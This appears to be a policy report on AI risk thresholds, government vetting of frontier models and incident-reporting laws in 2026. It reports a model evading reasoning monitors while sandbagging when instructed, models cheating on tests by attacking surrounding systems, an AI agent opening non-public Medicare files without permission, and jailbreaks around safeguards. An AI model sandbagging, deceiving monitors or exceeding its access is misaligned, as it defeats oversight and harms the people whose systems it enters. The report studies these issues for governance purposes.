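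AISI warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy, and built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route to a successful attack. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it "was solved the first time we used it".

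AISI announced the results on 1 December. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. When success rates jump from zero to 100%, there is no intermediate level at which to set an alert threshold. The results also came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

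AISI ran the range without a security team watching, and turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Yet AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

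In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need active defenders. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Adding defenders would therefore make results harder to compare. A model might fail against one institute's experienced team and succeed against another's trainees, even if both institutes tested it properly.

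### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"), evaluators may record a dangerous model as a weak one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether sandbagging caused a low score and comparing results from different kinds of assessment.

Sandbagging may be difficult to detect. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning that Astra produces before it acts, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed the model to underperform and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected. A clean monitoring record is therefore weak evidence that a low score is genuine. The finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

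A model can deliberately fail a capability test, but it can't fake taking over a network it has never seen. It can, however, fake good behaviour in a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra may have become better behaved, but it would have produced the same result if it had only recognised the test.

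### When nobody can say what would count

Even with more or better tests, evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that nobody has defined, because they don't know which results would count. In its former policy on cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic acknowledged that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present".

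Anthropic has defined its biological threshold, but applying it has proved difficult. When quick tests stopped giving a clear answer, the company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. It said the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Even direct evidence may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of making a weapon, and another 50 attempt it with a model's help. Five succeed without the model and nine with it, an increase from 10% to 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 22, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all.

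A trial with thousands of participants could establish that the true increase was eight points. The company would still have to decide whether eight points was "significant" help, because its threshold includes no figure. It could easily remove that part of the uncertainty by setting one before the trial began.

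## When governments hold back or vet a model

Developers publish a description of what would make them hold back a model. The US government also has a threshold for AI models' hacking ability, but it keeps the test and the level secret. In June 2026, before that threshold was due, the government used a separate power to cut off access to two models already in use.

### The order of 2 June

The threshold comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

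The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the director as the gatekeeper for individual models and notes that the role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. If one official does both jobs in secret, outsiders can't tell whether a surprising designation means a model is unusually capable or the threshold has moved.

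The public knows that the category is defined by cyber capability, but not what level qualifies a model or how that level is tested. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

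Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March. If the government uses its full 30 days, the partners receive the model on 31 March. The order doesn't specify how long they should have it before the public release. If they get two weeks, the release is on 14 April, 44 days after the model was ready.

The benefit of the delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If Hazel can find 500 serious flaws in common software and the partners fix ten a day during their two weeks, 360 will remain when attackers get the same model. A longer wait would leave fewer, but the order limits the government's review to a set number of days, regardless of how many flaws have been fixed.

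The length of the government's review was disputed. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Some administration officials had also compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the signed order rule this out. Nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for releasing a model.

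Formally, therefore, designation is an alert threshold. It brings a model to the government's attention, and the developer decides whether to cooperate. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers nevertheless cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as warning that designation itself "isn't voluntary at all". He is right about designation, since the NSA can test any model already on sale. Before release, however, it generally needs the developer to provide the model.

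A developer may not learn the result, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray also expects the voluntary arrangement to become less voluntary in practice. If most large developers take part, one that refuses may look reckless to customers and officials.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to what that section authorises, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

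On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its public model, Fable 5, and Mythos 5, a related model under tighter controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

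CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) emphasises that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users. To block the users covered by the ban, Anthropic had to cut off everyone.

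Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's lawsuit for government records on AI reviews, adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It also alleges that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

Mythos 5 came back first, but only for organisations that government agencies had approved as trusted partners. The government published neither their names nor its reasons for choosing them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August.

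Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit distribution of its most advanced models to vetted partners. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but hasn't confirmed first-hand. De Mooy also describes a two-week restricted launch of GPT-5.6.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had first made a set of security commitments. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 probably ended by the middle of July, if they began in late June and lasted two weeks.

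Anthropic therefore lost two products within hours, while OpenAI was apparently able to negotiate a gradual launch. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since delaying a new product is easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on, and the government may have learned from its first attempt. But without a published criterion, nobody outside the process can tell whether the decisions were based on how dangerous the models were or on the companies' relations with the White House.

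The customers had no warning. De Mooy notes that universities, banks and health systems discovered that the government could suddenly cut off access to an important supplier, with no published process for restoring it.

### Why the government acted

The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company called the order a "misunderstanding" over flaws in the model. On this account, both sides agreed that there was a weakness but disagreed about how serious it was.

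The directive was an odd response to a jailbreak, because it would have left the models available to any American who knew how to do it. Officials may have been mainly worried about foreign governments or criminals. Or they may have wanted both models offline and used export controls because those were the fastest legal power they had. Export controls apply to foreigners, so an order under them would target foreigners whatever the officials' concern was.

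Another possible explanation for the order is political. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration. Bad relations could have made officials quicker to act, but neither source establishes that bad relations were the reason for the order.

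The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation for the restriction. Anthropic understood it to be the reason at the time, and the restriction ended after the company made security commitments. But the evidence is one-sided, because it comes largely from the company that the government restricted.

The government applied no published threshold. The new benchmark was not due until 1 August, and the directive relied on a different legal power. Even a finished benchmark might not have helped, because it measures what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak is a failure of safeguards. Two equally capable models would get the same score even if one refused almost every harmful request and the other refused none.

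The existence of a jailbreak can't serve as a threshold either, because every leading model probably has one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though some attempts to bypass its safeguards had succeeded in the company's own tests. To treat developers consistently, the government would have to decide how often a jailbreak must work, and how dangerous the help it yields must be, before the government acts. It may have made such a judgement about Fable 5, but it hasn't published one.

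### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August without describing its contents, and industry partners were to discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House declined to publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified.

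Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

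Protect Democracy's lawsuit has since produced a list of documents, though none of the documents themselves. On 30 October, the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

| Records | Date | What the index describes |
|---|---|---|
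| One, of seven pages | 31 July 2026 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| One, of seven pages | 24 May 2026 | A draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority |
| 28, totalling 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release |

The messages show that officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework, and that they continued afterwards. The government says it is withholding the messages partly because it drew the partners from developers' confidential customer lists. If these lists are the only source of names, an organisation that isn't already a customer has little chance of approval. That would exclude many independent researchers and volunteers who maintain widely used software, even though they may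 be best placed to repair it.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to follow. One is a legal exemption for classified national security information, although officials had described the framework as unclassified in August. The document may contain some classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. But the government also said it could not release any part of the records. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

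### What other governments can do

The European Commission can restrict a model openly under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include asking a developer to withdraw a model from the market. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must give the legal basis and its reasons. It can require measures against a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

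| Body | What can set off action | Can it hold back a model? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under the June order | The NSA finds that a model has crossed its cyber threshold | No, unless the developer cooperates | The subject of the test, but not the test or the level |
| US Commerce Department | A national security concern | Yes, through export controls | The June restriction, but no criterion for it |
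| European Commission | A breach of the AI Act, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Yes, in the EU market | The law, the compute presumption and the procedure |
| UK AI Security Institute | An agreement with the developer | No | Many test results |

"Serious and substantiated concern" is not much more precise than "national security", so the Commission can also surprise a developer. The difference is that the developer can see the Commission's legal test, answer the evidence and challenge the decision in court.

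Exchanging letters takes time, which is a weakness. If thousands of people were using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, letters would be too slow, and the Commerce Department showed that it could get a model offline in an evening. Anthropic did not dispute that governments need such a power. It argued that they should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but end the suspension if they didn't give their reasons within a few days.

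The two measures also differ in who loses access. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the EU market, the company could still sell it in the United States. The June directive applied to foreign nationals everywhere, and because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, Americans lost access too.

As worded, the June directive would have stopped British staff at the AI Security Institute from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even for safety testing. Conner asks whether the August framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the institute, but it has not yet appeared in any public document.

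In China, product changes followed a draft export ban in October 2026. A draft has no legal force, but a company that expects a ban may change its products early to avoid withdrawing them in a hurry, as Anthropic had to. Customers can then lose access to a product before any official decides it is over a threshold.

### The case for secret criteria

A detailed description of the NSA's tests could help attackers. It might reveal which techniques the agency thinks an AI model could use, which systems it worries about and what it has overlooked. Some tests may also rely on unpatched software flaws.

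Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, head of policy at the AI company Scale, as warning that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale and the US testing centre have produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, and kept the data out of circulation so that models would not have seen it.

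Ordinary overfitting raises a model's score, which on a test of hacking ability would produce a false alarm that a developer has no reason to want. The danger is that a developer deliberately trains its model to fail. Suppose the threshold is solving 60 out of 100 tasks, and Hazel can solve 75. A developer that knew the tasks could train Hazel to refuse 20 of those it can solve, lowering its score to 55. Hazel would pass as safe but still be just as good at hacking everything else.

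Overfitting is a more direct problem in tests of safeguards, where a high score makes a model look safe. A developer could train its model to refuse every dangerous question in a published test but do little about slightly different ones. DualChem tests safeguards as well as ability. It found that, across roughly 30 models, the models usually answered even when they recognised a question might have a harmful use.

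These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. If Hazel's developer knew only that 60 was too many, it couldn't tell which tasks to make the model fail. It might stop improving Hazel's hacking skills just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed its A800 chip to fall just under the export limits the US published in 2022. Staying just under a chip limit can defeat its purpose, because buyers can make up the difference with more chips. But if the threshold directly measures dangerous ability, a developer that deliberately stays under it is doing what the government wants.

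### The case for published criteria

The simplest argument for publishing the criteria is that developers need to know which rules apply to them. Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not be able to predict whether its model is covered, and that companies and the public get no chance to comment on secret criteria. The order partly addresses the first concern by letting developers ask about models that are still in development. But it sets no deadline for answering, and a start-up without contacts in Washington may find it harder to get a reply.

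Published criteria would also make unequal treatment easier to detect. If the government had announced in May what kind of jailbreak would lead to a shutdown, outsiders could have checked its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June against that rule. Instead, they can only compare the two companies' treatment, without knowing whether the cases were alike.

A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake has little recourse, because the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Protect Democracy makes the broader point that courts can't review a decision they can't identify, and that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

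De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the maximum length of a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

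This mixture has a precedent in US export rules. De Mooy points out that they have long used published figures, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number, but the government could publish a description such as "can break into a moderately defended network without human help" and keep the simulated network secret.

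Such a sentence seems unlikely to help an attacker. OpenAI already publishes definitions of its cyber thresholds, and Britain's institute publishes its test results for named models. Protect Democracy isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the government could give it much of what it wants without revealing any tests.

The US government also recently told its civilian testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing evaluations of frontier models, according to reports that Senator Budd responded to in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the centre to keep publishing where possible, because its findings help other researchers and had exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. A classified warning about a model helps only the few people allowed to read it, so a company choosing between models usually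 couldn't use it.

An inspector with security clearance could check the parts of the NSA's work that must stay secret. The inspector could compare the scores of all the models reviewed in a year, determine whether the agency used the same threshold for each, and publish that finding without the scores. This would show whether the government holds different companies to the same standard, which was unclear after the events of June, but not whether the threshold was sensible.

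## Incident reports: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Some dangers will appear only when models are in use, however well a government tests them before release. Incident reports are meant to alert the government to these dangers. A reporting duty sets an alert threshold, usually based on harm that has already occurred, so lawmakers have to decide how much harm requires a report and when the developer's time to report it begins.

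The European Union and three American states have enacted laws that require AI incidents to be reported. A single death can be enough to require a report under the EU law, while the state laws mostly cover disasters and models that escape their developer's control.

### How much harm counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists them as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

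Two articles of the Act use this definition. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 to providers of "high-risk" systems. The high-risk category depends largely on a system's purpose and includes software for screening job applicants.

A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code adds a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. It is unclear whether a breach that causes none of the four harms must be reported, because the Act's definitions override the Code's. A company could argue that it doesn't have to report such a breach, although this reading would leave the deadline for breaches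 with little purpose.

California's SB 53 is harder to trigger. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
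- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

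The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, has the same four categories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions in both laws.

Suppose criminals use a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In the EU, the death could make this a serious incident. In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because the criminals controlled the model throughout, the model did not deceive its developer, and one death is far below the catastrophic level.

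The state definitions also exclude risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the duty by arguing that a rival's model would have given the same dangerous answer.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report public? | In force in December 2026? |
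|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No specific event | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | EU AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish | Yes, for signatories |
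| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | No duty to publish | Not in practice |
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No, but an anonymised summary each year from 2027 | Yes |
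| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but an anonymised summary each year from 2028 | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No, but an anonymised summary each year from 2029 | No, from 1 January 2027 |

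The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed act includes the 72-hour deadline and the two recipients. The other Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed on 19 May, about seven weeks before the governor signed the law.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. A report under Article 73 is therefore unlikely to be due before then.

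The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a developer has strong evidence by 3 March that its model has deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, but doesn't finish investigating until 20 March. Under New York's rule, the report is due on 6 March. Under California's, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it finished investigating, which would give it until 4 April. On that reading, the two due dates are 29 days apart, although the time allowed for reporting differs by only 12 days.

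Under New York's rule, a developer cannot gain time by investigating slowly, but the first report may be wrong. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks.

The EU Code splits the report into stages. The first report covers the known facts, such as what harm occurred and which model was involved, and the root cause analysis can follow. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All three state laws allow a developer to amend its first report.

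The state laws also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The duties of those who receive reports also differ. California's emergency office must review reports but has no deadline for acting on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider also may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the incident's cause until it has told the authorities. These duties make Article 73 the strongest of the reporting rules on paper, but it will be the last to apply in practice.

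### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

For the first six weeks or more, none of the developer deadlines would have been running, because they depend on what the developer knows. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices an incident the same day. If each rule had applied, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on when in August it found out:

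| Rule | Deadline if OpenAI found out on 1 August | Deadline if OpenAI found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| California, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

A report filed on 10 September would have missed the 72-hour and five-day deadlines, whichever day OpenAI found out about the incident. It would have met California's deadline if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August.

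But probably none of these rules required a report. California's was in force, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that, unlike New York's, it is not limited to models developed or operated in the state. However, the incident probably did not meet California's definition of what must be reported. Opening files does not in itself injure anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. The deception category would apply only if the agent had also misled OpenAI, for example by hiding its activity from the company's monitors, and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use much the same definition, and their laws had not yet taken effect.

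The EU Code fits the case better, because an AI agent that gets into non-public government files may well have caused a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how it got in and what the files contained. If they held patients' records, OpenAI might also have had to consider harm to fundamental rights, but that category covers breaches of EU law, which may not protect records on an Australian website.

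Whether EU law applied to the agent depends on the model it was using. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Code, however, commits its signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life. Article 73 would not have helped even if its high-risk rules had applied, because the report goes to the EU country where the incident occurred.

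None of these rules would have clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. They were written to inform the regulator that oversees the developer, but the victim of an incident may be elsewhere. The states' 24-hour rule comes closest because it lets the developer choose an authority that suits the incident. However, it applies only when someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

### Near misses

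If nobody misused the Medicare files, the incident may have been what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Reporting rules triggered by harm leave out most near misses, even when only luck prevented the harm.

Requiring reports only of incidents that cause enough harm makes it hard to see a problem growing. Suppose AI agents break into other organisations' systems 200 times a year and one break-in in 100 causes reportable harm. The regulator can expect about two reports that year, and about four the next year if break-ins double to 400. But if the incidents are independent, there is still about a 24% chance that it will receive two or fewer reports in the second year, so it may see no increase. If it received reports of every break-in, it would almost certainly notice the rise.

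Under the Code, a developer reports near misses only when it can reasonably link them to a serious incident, and it includes them in its report on that incident. Near misses without a serious incident would not lead to a report, however many there were.

The main exception is the states' deception category, which requires no injury or damage. It is still narrow, because an agent that broke into a bank would not meet it if the agent didn't try to deceive its developer. A much smaller break-in might qualify if the agent concealed it. Large developers in California also have to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The summary could include near misses inside the company, but the law doesn't require it to.

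### Too many reports

A legal duty to report to a government whenever an AI system could have caused harm could produce far more reports than officials can read. In-Q-Tel's definition of an AI incident is roughly this broad, covering undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes "immediate or potential harm". That breadth suits a company's own response team, which needs to investigate small failures before they become large ones.

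For example, the leading developers' agents might carry out 100 million tasks a day between them and exceed their permissions in one of every 50,000. That would produce 2,000 reports a day. If a government office had 20 analysts who each read 20 reports a day, it would read only a fifth of them. A report of a dangerous event would have an 80% chance of going unread unless the office had some way to pick it out.

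Raising the trigger from "potential" to "serious" harm would reduce the number of reports, but officials and developers would then have to agree on what is serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying that threshold uniformly as a key difficulty, particularly for high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (September 2025) does not cover incidents that developers report under Article 55.

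A better trigger might depend on what the agent did. Developers could report individually any case in which an agent entered someone else's system without permission or defeated the company's monitoring, and report only monthly totals for lesser failures. They could often tell from their logs whether an agent had done either, even before anyone knew what harm it had caused. Under this trigger, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case as soon as it established that the agent had no permission to open the files. The trigger would miss dangers that involve neither act, such as a model teaching someone to make a weapon, so it would have to supplement the harm-based duties.

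Developers may be reluctant to record near misses that could embarrass them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, suggests an anonymous channel through which engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal, alongside a mandatory repository under federal oversight. The state laws offer some similar protection by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but this also prevents customers, researchers and other developers from learning from the details. An annual anonymised summary may not help them much either, because so few companies make frontier models that a precise description could identify the one involved.

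### The American practices of October 2026

Federal agencies have also moved towards a trigger based on behaviour. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, reports that the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules, controls or safeguards.

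The practices follow the order in which a company would prepare for an incident, detect it, respond, recover and report it. A developer should watch for unexpected activity and shut down undesired behaviour. It should then confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work, and it should notify the government. NIST based the practices partly on its existing guidance for ordinary cybersecurity incidents and on its testing centre's experience with frontier models.

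An agent could meet this description without hurting anyone. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident before the agencies published the practices, but the practices would have covered it if the agent was in training or evaluation and opened the files without instruction. The practices also apply at a stage when EU law may not yet cover the model. But they are not legally binding, so they are most useful to companies that already want to report.

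Six technology companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have controls that prevent its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Internal teams and outside auditors report on those controls to an independent committee of the company's board. This reporting may help directors notice a pattern of near misses, but it does not ensure that a government or a victim hears about them.

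On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It could propose a federal protocol for incident reporting, with a single trigger and deadline. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect a month earlier, so developers will have to prepare for the 72-hour deadlines without knowing what the force will recommend.

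## Why the same system meets different responses

Institutions can treat an AI system alike under different rules, or differently under the same law. Three cases between January 2025 and December 2026 include examples of both. Two companies had to decide how widely to release models that could attack computer networks, five governments reacted to a chatbot from China, and regulators in Asia, Europe and North America responded to large numbers of sexualised images.

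### Two models that could attack a network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to only a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 much more widely. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, so it added safeguards against misuse. It also invited security professionals to apply for access to models with fewer restrictions.

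Anterola and colleagues use the releases of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as a case study. In their account, GPT-5.5 clearly crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and safeguards followed. Mythos Preview was better at hacking but triggered no provision of Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. They conclude that the responses differed because only one company had a formal threshold, and that a shared minimum would have made both companies strengthen their safeguards.

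Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview far more than OpenAI restricted its model, because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic's system card describes how the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The missing threshold does not explain this difference well, since it would lead one to expect Anthropic to restrict its model less than OpenAI did.

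GPT-5.5 did not trigger a new warning at OpenAI either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the company had already treated the earlier models GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High. Neither of those had completed The Last Ones, and the card reports that GPT-5.5 completed it once in ten attempts, not twice, as Anterola and colleagues cite from it. Britain's AI Security Institute concluded much the same about GPT-5.5 as about Mythos Preview, that it might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks once inside. So two companies with broadly similar outside evidence released their models differently, and the company without a threshold was stricter.

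The threshold did affect how far anyone could rely on each company's decision. Anthropic states in a footnote to its card that the choice to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a capable model changed its assessment of risk, but not to limit the release because of hacking. Anthropic could therefore have changed its mind without breaking any published cyber rule. OpenAI had less freedom because California's SB 53 can penalise a developer for not following its own framework. OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by releasing GPT-5.5 without the safeguards it had promised for High models.

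Commenters on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about that footnote. One reading is that the policy failed to control the release. A commenter objected that Anthropic may only have meant that the danger was specific and fell outside the general risks the policy covers. The second reading is probably closer to what Anthropic meant, but there is still a problem, because a policy on catastrophic risk omitted the risk that Anthropic found most pressing two months later.

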